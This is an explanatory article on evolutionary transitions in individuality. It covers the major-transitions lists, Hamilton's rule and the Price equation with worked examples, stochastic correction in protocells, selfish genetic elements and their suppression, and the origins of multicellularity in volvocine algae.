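# Evolutionary transitions in individuality and the emergence of higher-level agents

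## What a transition in individuality is and how one is recognised

An evolutionary transition in individuality is the process by which entities that once reproduced independently become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Genes that had copied themselves separately came to share genomes. An archaeon and a bacterium, two kinds of simple cell, merged into the eukaryotic cell, the complex kind from which animals, plants and fungi descend. Single cells gave rise to multicellular bodies, and some insects came to form colonies. These levels are nested, so a termite colony contains termites, which contain cells, which contain mitochondria, whose ancestors were free-living bacteria. Biologists call the smaller entities parts (or particles) and the larger unit a collective.

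The process is puzzling because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet things that could reproduce alone have stopped doing so. Mitochondria cannot multiply outside a cell, the workers of the higher termites have lost the ability to produce offspring, and nearly all the cells in a horse die with the horse. All descend from ancestors that reproduced by themselves, and biologists have to explain what their lineages gained by the change. They also have to explain why groups persist despite cheats, the parts that take the benefits of living in a group while putting their effort into their own reproduction. Other things being equal, cheats should outbreed their more helpful neighbours and the group should fall apart.

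### The lists of transitions

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the subject in its present form in 1995, in a book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, and a summary of it in *Nature*, *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmary and Maynard Smith, 1995). They were asking why complexity increases, a wider question than how individuality arises. They saw no theoretical reason why lineages should grow more complex with time, and suggested that where complexity had increased, the cause may have been a series of changes in how living things store and transmit information. They listed eight such changes. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, revised the list to seven.

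| The list of 1995 | The list of 2015 |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules to molecules in compartments | Protocells |
| Independent replicators to chromosomes | (now a stage in the origin of protocells) |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme to DNA genes and protein enzymes | Genetic code and translation, with prokaryotic cells |
| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) to eukaryotes | Eukaryotic cells |
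| Asexual clones to sexual populations | (now a stage in the origin of eukaryotic cells) |
| (absent) | Plastids |
| Single-celled eukaryotes to animals, plants and fungi | Multicellularity |
| Solitary individuals to colonies with non-reproductive castes | Eusocial animal societies |
| Primate societies to human societies with language | Societies with natural language |

Plastids (chloroplasts and related organelles in plants and algae) joined the list because they too began as free-living cells that another cell engulfed. *Early evolution without a tree of life* notes that half of the original eight transitions belong to early evolution, where evidence is thinnest. Biologists know far more about how bodies and insect colonies arose, because those transitions happened many times and mostly more recently.

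Both columns mix two kinds of event. In one, things that reproduced separately merge into something that reproduces as a whole. In the other, a new way of passing on information appears. The genetic code, which matches stretches of DNA or RNA to the building blocks of proteins, changed what a gene could specify. Language let people hand down knowledge without genes. Neither clearly turned independent reproducers into parts of a larger whole.

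Critics have complained from the beginning that the list of major transitions mixes different kinds of events. In a 2011 chapter, Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson called the framework "philosophically muddled and scientifically casual". Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, agrees. He compares eight versions of the list, including his own, and only eukaryotes, multicellularity and eusociality appear in all of them. He proposes counting all and only the events that produce a new population of evolutionary individuals. This criterion excludes the genetic code and language, keeps plastids, and adds some neglected cases, such as lichens and the more integrated colonial animals, of which the Portuguese man o' war is the clearest example.

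Sex mostly fails Herron's criterion. If sex had created a new individual, that individual would be the mated pair. But the two partners seldom have equal numbers of offspring over a lifetime, the death of one does not usually kill the other, and they often conflict over how much each should invest in the young.

Szathmáry defends the longer list's double character as "a feature rather than a bug", because anything that evolves must both multiply and inherit, so a history of the things that evolve should follow both. Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell object on different grounds that a list of mergers leaves out events that transformed the biosphere, such as the arrival of oxygen in the atmosphere. Herron answers that importance is an outcome and makes a poor criterion for membership. If only mergers with large consequences counted, nobody could ask what makes a merger consequential. Similarly,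 biologists can study division of labour as a result of transitions only if it isn't already part of the definition. Herron's position seems right for anyone who wants to know how conflict among parts ends. Szathmáry's argument is a good reason to write a history of both kinds of event, but a weak reason to expect a single explanation to fit them.

In a 1997 review of the book, David Queller divided the mergers into two types. Fraternal transitions unite relatives of one species, such as the cells of a body or the ants of a colony. Egalitarian transitions unite unlike partners, such as the archaeon and the bacterium. Queller predicts different histories for the two types in a table in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*. Like units are interchangeable, so the first advantage of joining is scale, and some members can later give up reproduction because their relatives reproduce for them. Unlike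 units bring different abilities from the start, so the first advantage is division of labour, and both partners go on reproducing. Kinship restrains conflict in fraternal transitions. In egalitarian ones, Queller attributes the restraint to mutual dependence, while Szathmáry attributes it to fairness in reproduction, meaning that neither partner can multiply at the other's expense.

### What selection and cooperation require

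Selection can act on collectives if they meet the standard conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. The members of a population must differ from one another, the differences must affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring must resemble their parents. An evolutionary individual is a member of any population that meets these conditions, so it need not be an organism. Clarke (2016), in *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality*, recalls how this changed an old debate over whether selection can act on groups. A horse is a group of cells, and selection plainly acts on horses, so the open question is which other groups meet the conditions.

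Lewontin's conditions leave the cheats untouched. For those the usual starting point is a rule of W. D. Hamilton's, which states when selection favours an act that costs the actor offspring and brings offspring to someone else. In the form that West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, give it, selection favours the act when

rB − C > 0

Here C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely than chance the two are to share a gene. Clones have r = 1, and full siblings in an ordinary sexual species have r = 1/2. A cell that stops dividing to feed an identical neighbour passes on more copies of its genes than it would by dividing, if the neighbour gains more offspring than the cell gives up. This is a large part of the answer to the opening puzzle, at least for fraternal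 transitions. Partners of different kinds lack this relatedness, so helping must benefit the helper in some other way. For instance, a symbiont that can spread only through its host's offspring benefits from helping the host reproduce.

### The Price equation

Hamilton's rule covers a single act. Multilevel selection is selection among parts and among collectives at the same time. Studying it requires a way to add the two together, and the most common one comes from an equation that George Price extended to groups in 1972.

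Take a population of parts that live in groups. Part i has a trait with value zᵢ (for cooperation, 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it does not) and leaves wᵢ offspring, all of which inherit the trait exactly. Write z̄ and w̄ for the averages over the whole population. In the next generation a part's trait appears as many times as the part has offspring, so the new average of the trait is the average of w × z divided by w̄. Subtracting the old average gives the change:

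Δz̄ = [average of (w × z) − w̄ × z̄] / w̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

The expression in square brackets is by definition the covariance of w and z, which measures how much they rise and fall together. So far, the equation means only that a trait spreads when its bearers leave more offspring than average.

Groups come in at the next step. Write each part's trait and fitness as the average of its group (Zₖ and Wₖ for group k) plus the part's own deviation from that average. Within any group the deviations add up to zero, so when one multiplies out the covariance the mixed terms vanish and two remain:

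w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(Wₖ, Zₖ) + average of Covₖ(w, z)

The first term on the right measures selection between groups, which is whether groups with more of the trait have higher average output. The second measures selection within groups, which is whether parts with the trait leave more offspring than their groupmates. Both terms weight each group in proportion to its size.

The two terms have opposite signs in the following example. Two groups have ten members each, with eight cooperators in the first and two in the second. Each member leaves 2 offspring plus 5 times the fraction of cooperators in its group, minus 1 if it is a cooperator itself.

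| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (0.80) | 2 of 10 (0.20) | 10 of 20 (0.50) |
| Offspring of each cooperator | 5 | 2 | |
| Offspring of each non-cooperator | 6 | 3 | |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 40 of 52 (0.77) | 4 of 28 (0.14) | 44 of 80 (0.55) |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups but rises in the population as a whole. The equation accounts for this paradox exactly. Average output is 5.2 in the first group and 2.8 in the second, which is 1.2 above and below the population's average of 4. The groups' shares of cooperators are 0.3 above and below the average of 0.5. The covariance between groups is therefore 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, and dividing by the average fitness of 4 gives +0.09. Within each group, a cooperator leaves one fewer offspring than a non-cooperator, so the covariance is −1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16,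 or −0.04 after dividing by 4. The sum is +0.05, which matches the rise from 0.50 to 0.55.

Hamilton's rule gives the same result. The average cooperator lives in a group where the share of cooperators, counting itself, is 0.68, while the average non-cooperator lives in one where the share is 0.32. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness (r) within these groups. With B = 5 for the group as a whole and C = 1, rB − C is 0.8. This is above zero, so cooperation spreads.

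The overall share of cooperators does not rise for long. If both groups keep growing by the same rule and never exchange members, it climbs to about 0.62 in the third generation and falls from the fourth on. By then almost the whole population belongs to the first group, so hardly any difference between groups remains for selection to act on, and the share of cooperators within that group keeps falling. A lasting gain needs some process that keeps making new groups that differ from one another.

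Clarke considers using the two terms to measure how far a transition has gone, by dividing the strength of selection between groups by the total strength of selection between and within groups, ignoring plus and minus signs. The result is 0 for free-living parts and 1 for a completed transition. The two groups of ten score 0.09 out of 0.13, or 0.69, which is high for twenty parts in two loose clusters. Clarke's own example shows that the measure can be badly wrong. If taller giraffes do better, and a biologist assigns all the tall ones to one group and all the short ones to another, no height differences remain within either group. All of the selection then counts as selection between groups and the score is 1, even though the groups exist only on paper and the giraffes live and breed as before.

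Clarke defines a collection of living parts as an evolutionary individual to the degree that it has mechanisms that give it a capacity to respond to selection as a collection. Growth from a single cell is one such mechanism, because it removes inherited differences among the parts. Early separation of the germ line, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm, is another, because it prevents the remaining cells from founding lineages of their own. The definition requires only a capacity to respond because selection may not occur in every generation. If every animal in a population happened to leave the same number of young, there would be no selection in that generation, but it would be odd to conclude that the animals had stopped being individuals.

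### Two meanings of group fitness

In the Price equation, a group's fitness is the average number of offspring its parts leave. But when biologists speak of a wolf's fitness, they mean the number of new wolves it produces, not the number of cells. Szathmáry, following earlier authors, distinguishes these as multilevel selection types 1 and 2. In type 1, biologists count the parts, and groups matter as surroundings that help or hinder them. In type 2, they count the groups, and a group's fitness is the number of daughter groups it founds.

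The two can agree. If the groups in the example split into new groups of ten, the first would found five and the second two. They can also come apart: a body that grows to twice the size of its neighbours and leaves no young has succeeded in the first sense and failed in the second. For a transition the second sense is the one that finally counts, since only things with offspring of their own can meet Lewontin's conditions. Szathmáry accordingly describes transitions as beginning with selection of the first type and moving to the second. Replicating molecules on a mineral surface merely have neighbours. Once membranes enclose them and the compartments divide, a compartment has daughters that can inherit its contents. (Richard Michod describes such a change as a transfer of fitness from the parts to the collective.)

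Division into daughter groups also restores the differences between groups in each generation, which did not happen in the two endlessly growing groups. A daughter that starts from a few members will by chance contain a larger or smaller share of cooperators than its parent, and one that starts from a single member contains only one type.

### The two-part test

West and colleagues offer a test with two conditions for when a transition is complete. The first is mutual dependence, meaning that entities that could replicate independently before the transition can afterwards replicate only as part of the larger unit. The second is that conflict within the unit is negligible, so that one can treat the whole as a single thing whose traits serve its own reproduction. The sorted giraffes nominally meet the second condition, since height doesn't vary within either group, but they fail the first because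 a giraffe can breed without the rest of its group.

Some cooperative groups meet only one of the two conditions, or neither. Dictyostelid slime moulds meet neither, because they live as single cells for many generations, gather into a multicellular fruiting body only when their environment turns harsh, and have thriving cheats among them. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can still breed without the soldiers. In *Melipona* bees the colony is indispensable to its members, yet 5 to 14 per cent of individuals wastefully compete to become queens. Honeybees and leaf-cutter ants meet both conditions. Humans meet neither by this standard, although Szathmáry lists societies with language as the last transition. This disagreement is mostly about definitions and hardly at all about the facts of human life.

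The test is stricter than Hamilton's rule, as the example of the two groups shows. If the benefit of cooperation rises from 5 to 50, cooperators spread much faster through the population. But within each group they still leave one fewer offspring than non-cooperators, so selection within groups still favours cheats. West and colleagues conclude that a larger benefit cannot make up for low relatedness on the way to a transition. A transition requires removing the conflict itself, through either very high relatedness or a mechanism that stops parts from profiting at the group's expense.

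Self-sacrifice is also not the test of a transition, because it can occur without producing a higher-level individual. Some bacteria, for example, burst and die to release substances that harm their competitors, which is as completely altruistic as the behaviour of a sterile worker insect.

Both conditions call for judgement. Every organism depends on others (a lion needs zebras to eat and a mate to breed with), so mutual dependence has to refer to a particular group, such as the cells of a male lion. There is no agreed threshold for "negligible" conflict. Clarke reports that some theorists draw the line where selection between groups outweighs selection within them, while others require nearly all selection to act between groups. The answer can even differ between traits of the same organism. A plant's nuclear genes generally produce traits that raise the plant's reproduction, but genes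 outside the nucleus sometimes make its male parts sterile, which favours those genes but harms the plant. West and colleagues therefore care less about whether a species has "made" the transition than about which conditions raise dependence or lower conflict.

Herron's criterion and this test also have different requirements. Collectives can vary, reproduce and pass on their differences while their parts are still in conflict, and Herron wants to include such incomplete cases in the study because they show the process under way. These collectives are evolutionary individuals of a sort, but they are not yet fitness-maximising units, meaning collectives with so little internal conflict that their traits look designed to increase their own reproduction.

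### Evolutionary individuals and agents

West and colleagues also call a fitness-maximising unit a "maximizing agent", which they acknowledge is a heuristic. It lets a biologist study a bird's behaviour without modelling trillions of cells, and it indicates when to expect adaptations that serve the whole group. Philosophers and computer scientists use "agent" more broadly, to mean a system whose behaviour one can predict well by treating it as pursuing a goal, whatever the goal.

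An agent in this broader sense need not be an evolutionary individual. The best example is the mule, which Clarke discusses. A mule develops from a single cell, keeps its germ cells apart from the rest of its body and has a complex immune system. It looks for food and mates, and people can handle it better if they consider what it wants. It almost never has offspring, so it barely participates in natural selection, but it is as much an agent as a horse is.

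Something can also be an evolutionary individual without being an agent. Early protocells that divided, differed in their contents and passed those contents on would have met all of Lewontin's conditions. Chemistry alone would have been enough to predict what such a droplet did next, without assuming that it had a goal. Establishing that something is an evolutionary individual requires studying a population over generations to see what varies and what offspring inherit, whereas one can establish that it is an agent by watching a single specimen and seeing whether assuming a goal helps to predict its behaviour.

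## Genes that share a genome: how conflict among parts is suppressed

Early genes were probably separate molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that can both store information and speed up reactions. Without modern enzymes, copying was inaccurate. Longer molecules pick up more errors per copy, so only short ones could have kept their sequence. A primitive genome would therefore have consisted of many small pieces that each copied themselves and competed with one another. *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection* describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman in which short RNAs that did nothing useful replicated faster than working ones and took over.

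Mutual need does not stop the fastest-copying molecule from displacing the others. Suppose several kinds of RNA each catalyse a different step in making the building blocks they all need to grow, so that production stops if any kind is missing. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, a review of models of early replication, gives the growth rate of each kind in a well-mixed solution as r × M, where r is its own copying speed and M is the supply of building blocks. Because M is the same for every kind, changing it does not alter which kind grows fastest. The kind with the highest r displaces the others, M falls to zero, and the remaining kind dies out too.

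### The stochastic corrector

In 1987 Szathmáry and László Demeter showed that compartments that divide can prevent this collapse. In their stochastic corrector model, two kinds of RNA inside small membrane-bound cells copy themselves independently, one faster than the other. A cell needs both kinds to grow, and grows best with a particular mixture. When the number of molecules reaches a limit, the cell splits and each molecule goes at random to one of the two daughters. Molecules rarely move between cells.

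In a small example, A copies itself three times as fast as B. Every cell starts with four molecules and divides when it has eight, giving four to each daughter. A cell that starts with two of each makes about three new As and one new B, so it divides with five As and three Bs. The other rows use the same calculation, rounded to whole molecules.

| Cell starts with | Contents at division | Its two daughters |
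|---|---|---|
| 2 A, 2 B | 5 A, 3 B | 6 times in 7: (2 A, 2 B) and (3 A, 1 B); otherwise (1 A, 3 B) and (4 A), which dies |
| 3 A, 1 B | 7 A, 1 B | always (3 A, 1 B) and (4 A), which dies |
| 1 A, 3 B | 3 A, 5 B | 6 times in 7: (2 A, 2 B) and (1 A, 3 B); otherwise (3 A, 1 B) and (4 B), which dies |

From 100 balanced cells, the first round of division produces about 86 balanced cells, 86 with a single B, 14 with three Bs and 14 dead cells. The number of balanced cells is 86 again after the second round and 94 after the third, and it keeps growing. B's share of the molecules in living cells drops at first but levels off at about a third. In one large pot with the same copying speeds, B's share would fall from 50 per cent to 38, 27 and 19 over the first three doublings and then continue towards zero.

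A still replicates faster than B inside every cell that has both, and this is the negative within-group term of the Price equation. But because cells divide their contents at random, some daughters get a larger share of B than their parent had, and cells that lack either A or B die. In the full model, cells with a good mixture of the two also grow faster than the rest.

This correction works only when each cell contains few molecules. If a cell had thousands, each daughter would receive nearly the same mixture as its parent, and cells would differ too little for selection between them to have much effect. Yet with few molecules, a daughter is likely to miss an essential gene, and biologists call the resulting loss of fitness the assortment load. If each copy goes to either daughter with equal chance, a gene with five copies will miss a given daughter in one division out of 32 on average.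 At that rate, 73 per cent of daughters receive every gene if the cell has ten such genes, but only 4 per cent do if it has a hundred.

More copies per gene would reduce the losses, but Szilágyi, Kovács and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells*, point out that they also dilute favourable mutations and add harmful ones. Estimates of how many kinds of gene such a cell could keep therefore vary widely. Hubai and Kun (2016), in *Maximal gene number maintainable by stochastic correction*, estimated about a hundred, whereas *The advantages and disadvantages of horizontal gene transfer* suggests that more than a handful is unrealistic.

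### Genes joined in a chromosome

Joining the genes end to end removes most of the assortment load, because one molecule carries the whole set into a daughter. It also gives the genes a common fate, because a gene in the middle of a chromosome cannot make extra copies of itself without copying its neighbours. Genes on the same molecule therefore stop competing to replicate faster within the cell.

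Chromosomes are hard to evolve because a chromosome of n genes takes n times as long to copy as a single gene, so it loses ground to loose genes inside the cell. Szilágyi and Kovács's group simulated protocells that needed three genes, A, B and C, which could join, break apart and recombine. Chromosomes spread in every case examined, despite copying more slowly. In one typical run, about half of all genes ended up in three-gene chromosomes, mostly ABC, and another fifth in six-gene ones, mostly ABCABC. Only 6 per cent remained single. When cells divided at twelve genes, six-gene chromosomes did badly because a dividing cell held two of them, and half the time both went to the same daughter and left the other empty.

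Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023), in *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*, observed something similar in the laboratory. They put two RNAs into water droplets in oil. One encoded an enzyme that copies RNA and the other an enzyme that makes one of RNA's building blocks, so each needed the other. In repeated rounds, the researchers let the RNAs replicate, diluted the droplets and shook them so that they fused and split.

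After 79 rounds, some molecules carried both genes joined end to end. Two mutations occurred in 89 per cent of the 47 linked molecules that the team sequenced, but in fewer than 40 per cent of the unlinked copying-enzyme RNAs, which suggests that the linked form had been reproducing as its own lineage. It was still rare, at less than a tenth of the concentration of either separate RNA. The experiment therefore supports the claim that linkage can arise and persist, but not yet that linked molecules outcompete separate ones. In a control run without occasional heavy dilution, parasitic RNAs multiplied until both useful RNAs became undetectable.

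### Meiosis as a lottery

Sexual reproduction lets genes in the same genome compete again. Most animals carry two versions of each chromosome, one from each parent, and pass on only one in each egg or sperm. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each version a one-half chance of being passed on. As long as the odds are equal, a gene can leave more copies only by helping the whole animal have more offspring, which also benefits every other gene in the animal.

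Genes called segregation distorters break this rule. The best known is the t haplotype of the house mouse, a block of linked genes that covers about a third of chromosome 17. A male with one t chromosome and one normal one makes equal numbers of both kinds of sperm, but *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* explains that the t genes produce a poison that impairs the swimming of sperm and an antidote that protects only the sperm carrying t. Such males can pass t to as many as 99 per cent of their offspring. In the crosses that *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports, 89.7 per cent of 175 pups inherited t from their fathers, while 51.8 per cent of 203 pups inherited it from their mothers, in whom t does not bias inheritance.

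Most versions of t also carry mutations that kill any embryo with two copies. If this were the only harmful effect and mice mated at random, the fraction of adults carrying t would settle at 1 − √(1/m − 1), where m is the rate at which males transmit it. For m = 0.9 this is two thirds. Yet according to *Two isoforms of the RAC-specific guanine nucleotide exchange factor TIAM2 act oppositely*, only about 10 per cent of wild mice carry t. Other harmful effects must therefore keep its frequency down.

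In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, a complex of genes called Segregation Distorter kills sperm that carry the other copy of the chromosome if that copy contains Responder, a run of repeated DNA. Most of the surviving sperm carry the distorter, and if the killing is complete, all the offspring inherit it. The killing also reduces the male's fertility. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 90 strains from a natural population to learn why the distorter stays rare. A fly can escape the killing by losing Responder or by carrying a suppressor elsewhere in its genome, and the survey found that suppressors were the widespread defence.

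### The parliament of genes

In 1971, Egbert Leigh predicted that suppressors would be common. A distorter helps itself and perhaps some genes linked to it, but it makes the animal reproduce less, so nearly all its other genes leave fewer copies. A mutation in any of those thousands of genes will tend to spread if it disables the distorter. Leigh called the whole genome a parliament of genes and this majority the commonwealth.

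Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled when the other genes in a genome should suppress a distorter, a gene that increases its own transmission by pushing some trait of the organism, such as the sex ratio of its young, away from the value that is best for the organism. A distorter of strength k reduces its carrier's offspring by a fraction c and reaches (1 + t)/2 of the offspring of a parent with one copy, where c and t both rise with k. It spreads if t(1 − c) is greater than c. A suppressor that reduces its carrier's offspring by a fraction s then spreads if s is less than c, because its carriers lose fewer offspring than they would to the distortion. Once the suppressor is common, the distorter loses its advantage and disappears.

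With the curves that Scott and West use as an illustration (t = 0.87k and c = 0.9k^1.5) and a suppressor that lowers fitness by 5 per cent, a distorter with k = 0.1 reaches 54 per cent of offspring and lowers its carrier's fitness by about 3 per cent, so it escapes suppression. With k = 0.3, it reaches 63 per cent and lowers fitness by 15 per cent, and the suppressor spreads. The suppressor begins to spread when k is near 0.15. But selection among distorters favours stronger mutants until k is about 0.3, which is strong enough for the suppressor to spread. Real suppressors may lower fitness by much less than 5 per cent. One in *Drosophila simulans*, Nmy, destroys the messenger RNA of a sex-ratio distorter.

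Suppressors do not appear instantly, so Scott and West also calculated the average distortion over long periods. If distorters and suppressors arise at equal rates per gene, the average is k × θ/(1 − θ), where θ is the fraction of the genome that gains from the distortion. For the human genes that would gain from an excess of daughters, θ is about 0.04, which gives an average of about 4 per cent of k. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate does not change the average, because it speeds up the appearance of distorters and suppressors equally.

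Sex-ratio distorters in fruit flies fit the theory well. Populations of *D. simulans* with stronger distorters also have stronger suppression, and laboratory populations given a distorter have evolved suppressors. Crosses between species can produce badly skewed sex ratios, apparently because hybrids inherit old distorters without the matching suppressors.

The model is narrower in scope than Leigh's idea. Scott and West note that it doesn't cover Segregation Distorter, which gains by killing rival sperm rather than by altering a trait of the fly. Suppressors also don't always benefit the majority of genes. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes a yeast gene, *wtf18-2*, that blocks a related driver's poison only in the spores that inherit *wtf18-2*. It therefore gains an unfair share of the surviving spores while limiting the driver's share.

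### Frank's model of repressed competition

The biologist Steven Frank has a general model of such contests. Frank, in *Kin selection and virulence in the evolution of protocells and parasites* (1994), applied it to chromosomes in protocells, and Frank (2009), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, extended it to groups in general. Each part puts some effort z, between 0 and 1, into grabbing resources from its groupmates. If the group's average is g, the part's fitness is

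w = (z/g) × (1 − g)

The first factor is the part's share and the second is what the group has to divide, which shrinks as competition rises. To find the stable level z*, take a population in which everyone plays z* and consider a mutant that plays z* + x. Its groupmates resemble it to the degree r, so its group averages z* + rx. At the stable level a tiny x brings no gain, and setting the derivative of log w to zero gives

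1/z* − r/z* − r/(1 − z*) = 0, so z* = 1 − r

The group's output, 1 − z*, is then equal to r.

| Relatedness r | Competition z* | Group output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In the middle row, when every part plays 0.5, each has a fitness of 0.5. A mutant that plays 0.6 is in a group with an average of 0.55 and has a fitness of 0.491. One that plays 0.4 has a fitness of 0.489, so both mutants do worse than parts that play 0.5.

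Frank's 1994 simulations of protocells came within about 0.01 of the formula in most cases. If each cell starts with k chromosomes and a fraction m of them move between cells each generation, r is 1/[k − (k − 1)(1 − m)²]. When a tenth of them move, r is 0.64 for four chromosomes per cell and 0.26 for sixteen. Having few chromosomes per cell and closed membranes therefore keeps r high and reduces competition. The stochastic corrector also requires both conditions.

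Relatedness can't explain the peace between the two versions of a gene in an animal with unrelated parents. Each makes up half of a group of two, so r is 0.5 from its relation to itself alone, and the model predicts a group that wastes half its output. Policing, meaning any mechanism that removes the gain a part could make at the group's expense, can do better. Let policing divide a fraction a of the resources equally and prevent the same fraction of competition. A part's share becomes a + (1 − a)(z/g), the group's output becomes 1 − (1 − a)g, and the stable level is z* = (1 − r)/[1 − a(1 − r)]. For r = 0.5:

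| Fraction shared equally, a | Tendency to compete z* | Competition that takes place, (1 − a)z* | Group output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Actual competition falls to zero when all shares are equal, as in fair meiosis, even though r has not changed. The tendency to compete, z*, rises as shares become more equal, because the model assigns no penalty to a futile attempt. If attempts carried any penalty, full sharing would bring z* to zero too. Frank compares the result to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless until someone brings it to the surface. The hybrid flies with skewed sex ratios are a fair example of what happens when the suppression is lost.

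The table leaves out the fitness that parts lose by policing. When the parts that police bear this loss themselves, and groupmates resemble each other in policing as much as in competing, Frank's equations imply that policing starts to spread only if the fitness lost per unit of policing is below 1 − r. Close relatives have little to gain from policing because they compete little anyway. Less related parts can gain a lot, which may explain why enforcement matters so much in genomes.

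### The conflict that remains

Transposable elements, stretches of DNA that insert copies of themselves at new places in the genome, can spread even though meiosis is fair at each place. An element at one position reaches half of the offspring, but one with copies at ten positions that sort independently misses only about one offspring in a thousand. In 1980, Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick argued in *Nature* that such DNA can spread without benefiting the organism, and Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza argued the same in another *Nature* paper that year. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) recounts this history. Remains of transposable elements make up nearly half of the human genome. The harm these elements do falls on all genes alike, so selection across the whole genome favours reducing it.

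Some distorters also last much longer than the theory of suppression would suggest. Most either spread to the whole population or vanish, but *Ancient gene drives* discusses several that may have stayed at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years, and the t haplotype is probably 1.5 to 2 million years old. Nobody has definitively identified a distorter in humans, but this is only weak evidence that humans have none. *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans* notes that researchers usually come across distorters by accident in controlled crosses.

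Genomes nevertheless pass the two-part test of West and colleagues about as well as anything does. Nearly all genes depend on the rest of the genome for their copying, and the test allows conflict if it is negligible. The remaining conflict also tends to be limited to a few matters, above all the making of eggs and sperm. A male mouse with the t haplotype has many sperm that swim badly, which harms him but benefits t. But t gains as much as any other gene when he finds food or escapes a cat, so his eyes, legs and caution still look designed for the reproduction of the whole mouse.

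## Green algae from single cells to Volvox: Michod's account of fitness transfer

Growth from a single cell leaves little conflict among the cells of a body, but the volvocine algae, about 50 species of freshwater green algae, suggest that kinship alone does not make cells specialise. In the colonial species, all the cells of a colony descend from one cell, often by just a few divisions. Yet only the larger colonies have both germ cells, which reproduce the colony, and somatic cells, which only keep it alive. Michod (2006), in *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, proposed what else specialisation requires.

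### The living series

The simplest volvocine alga is *Chlamydomonas*, a single cell that swims with two whip-like flagella. The largest are species of *Volvox*, hollow-looking spheres up to 3 millimetres across. Biologists often arrange the genera between them in order of complexity. The cell numbers below come from Michod and from *Gene loss during a transition to multicellularity*.

| Genus | Number of cells | Division of labour |
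|---|---|---|
| *Chlamydomonas* | 1 | None: the cell swims, then divides |
| *Gonium* | 8–16 | None |
| *Eudorina* | 32 | None |
| *Pleodorina* | 64–128 | Partial: some cells only swim, the rest swim and later reproduce |
| *Volvox* | 500–50,000 | Sterile swimming cells and reproductive cells |

The best-studied species is *Volvox carteri*, which Umen (2020) describes in detail in *Volvox and volvocine green algae*. About 2,000 small somatic cells cover the surface and propel the colony with their flagella. Just beneath them are 12 to 16 large reproductive cells, which have no flagella. Clear jelly makes up about 99 per cent of the colony's volume. Each reproductive cell divides into a complete young colony inside its parent. After the young hatch, the parent's somatic cells age and die. A generation takes 48 hours in the laboratory. Other *Volvox* species separate the two roles less strictly.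 In *V. aureus*, for example, reproductive cells form late, sometimes from cells that were already somatic.

Dividing labour has an unusually clear advantage for these algae. *Asymmetry, division of labour and the evolution of ageing in multicellular organisms* explains that a volvocine cell can't divide while it has flagella, because the same organelles anchor the flagella and help organise cell division. An alga that stops swimming may sink, miss nutrients or fail to escape a predator. A single cell therefore has to alternate between surviving and reproducing, whereas a colony can do both at once if some cells keep swimming while others divide.

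In *V. carteri*, unequal divisions in the embryo produce large cells that become germ cells and small cells that become somatic cells, though nobody knows how a cell's size determines its fate. The gene *regA* then keeps the somatic cells somatic. It encodes a protein, found only in those cells, that switches other genes on or off. Biologists have not yet identified the genes it controls directly.

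Michod cites evidence that a gene for sterile soma in *V. carteri* descends from one that helped single-celled ancestors trade reproduction against survival. On this account, the ancestral cell's temporary delay in reproduction became permanent in somatic cells. Umen reports that volvocine genomes differ little in size or in how much protein they encode, which suggests that *Volvox* evolved mostly through such changes to genes its ancestors already had.

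### Steps gained and lost

The first step towards a colony may have been small. A single-celled volvocine grows to about 2ⁿ times its starting size and then divides n times in quick succession, so a cell that has grown eightfold splits into eight. If the eight daughters stay together for a while, they form a colony that began as a single cell. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, point out that such colonies would have had little internal conflict without evolving any mechanism to prevent it.

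David Kirk, who did much to make *Volvox* a laboratory organism, listed twelve steps from a *Chlamydomonas*-like ancestor to *V. carteri*. The early steps include cells sticking together, genetic control of cell number and conversion of the cell wall into a shared jelly. Later steps include expansion of the jelly, partial and then complete separation of germ and soma, and unequal cell division. The living genera in the table are not necessarily successive stages in this sequence.

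Lindsey, Rosenzweig and Herron (2021), in *Phylotranscriptomics points to multiple independent origins of multicellularity and cellular differentiation*, conclude that multicellularity arose at least twice in these algae and that no living lineage returned to single cells. They compared 40 genes across 68 strains and related species. Many earlier trees relied on five chloroplast genes and put all the colonial species on one branch. In the new tree, *Gonium* and *Volvox* are more closely related to the single-celled *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* than to the Tetrabaenaceae, a family of small colonial algae whose closest relative is another single-celled species. A single origin followed by two returns to single cells would also fit the tree, but it requires three changes instead of two.

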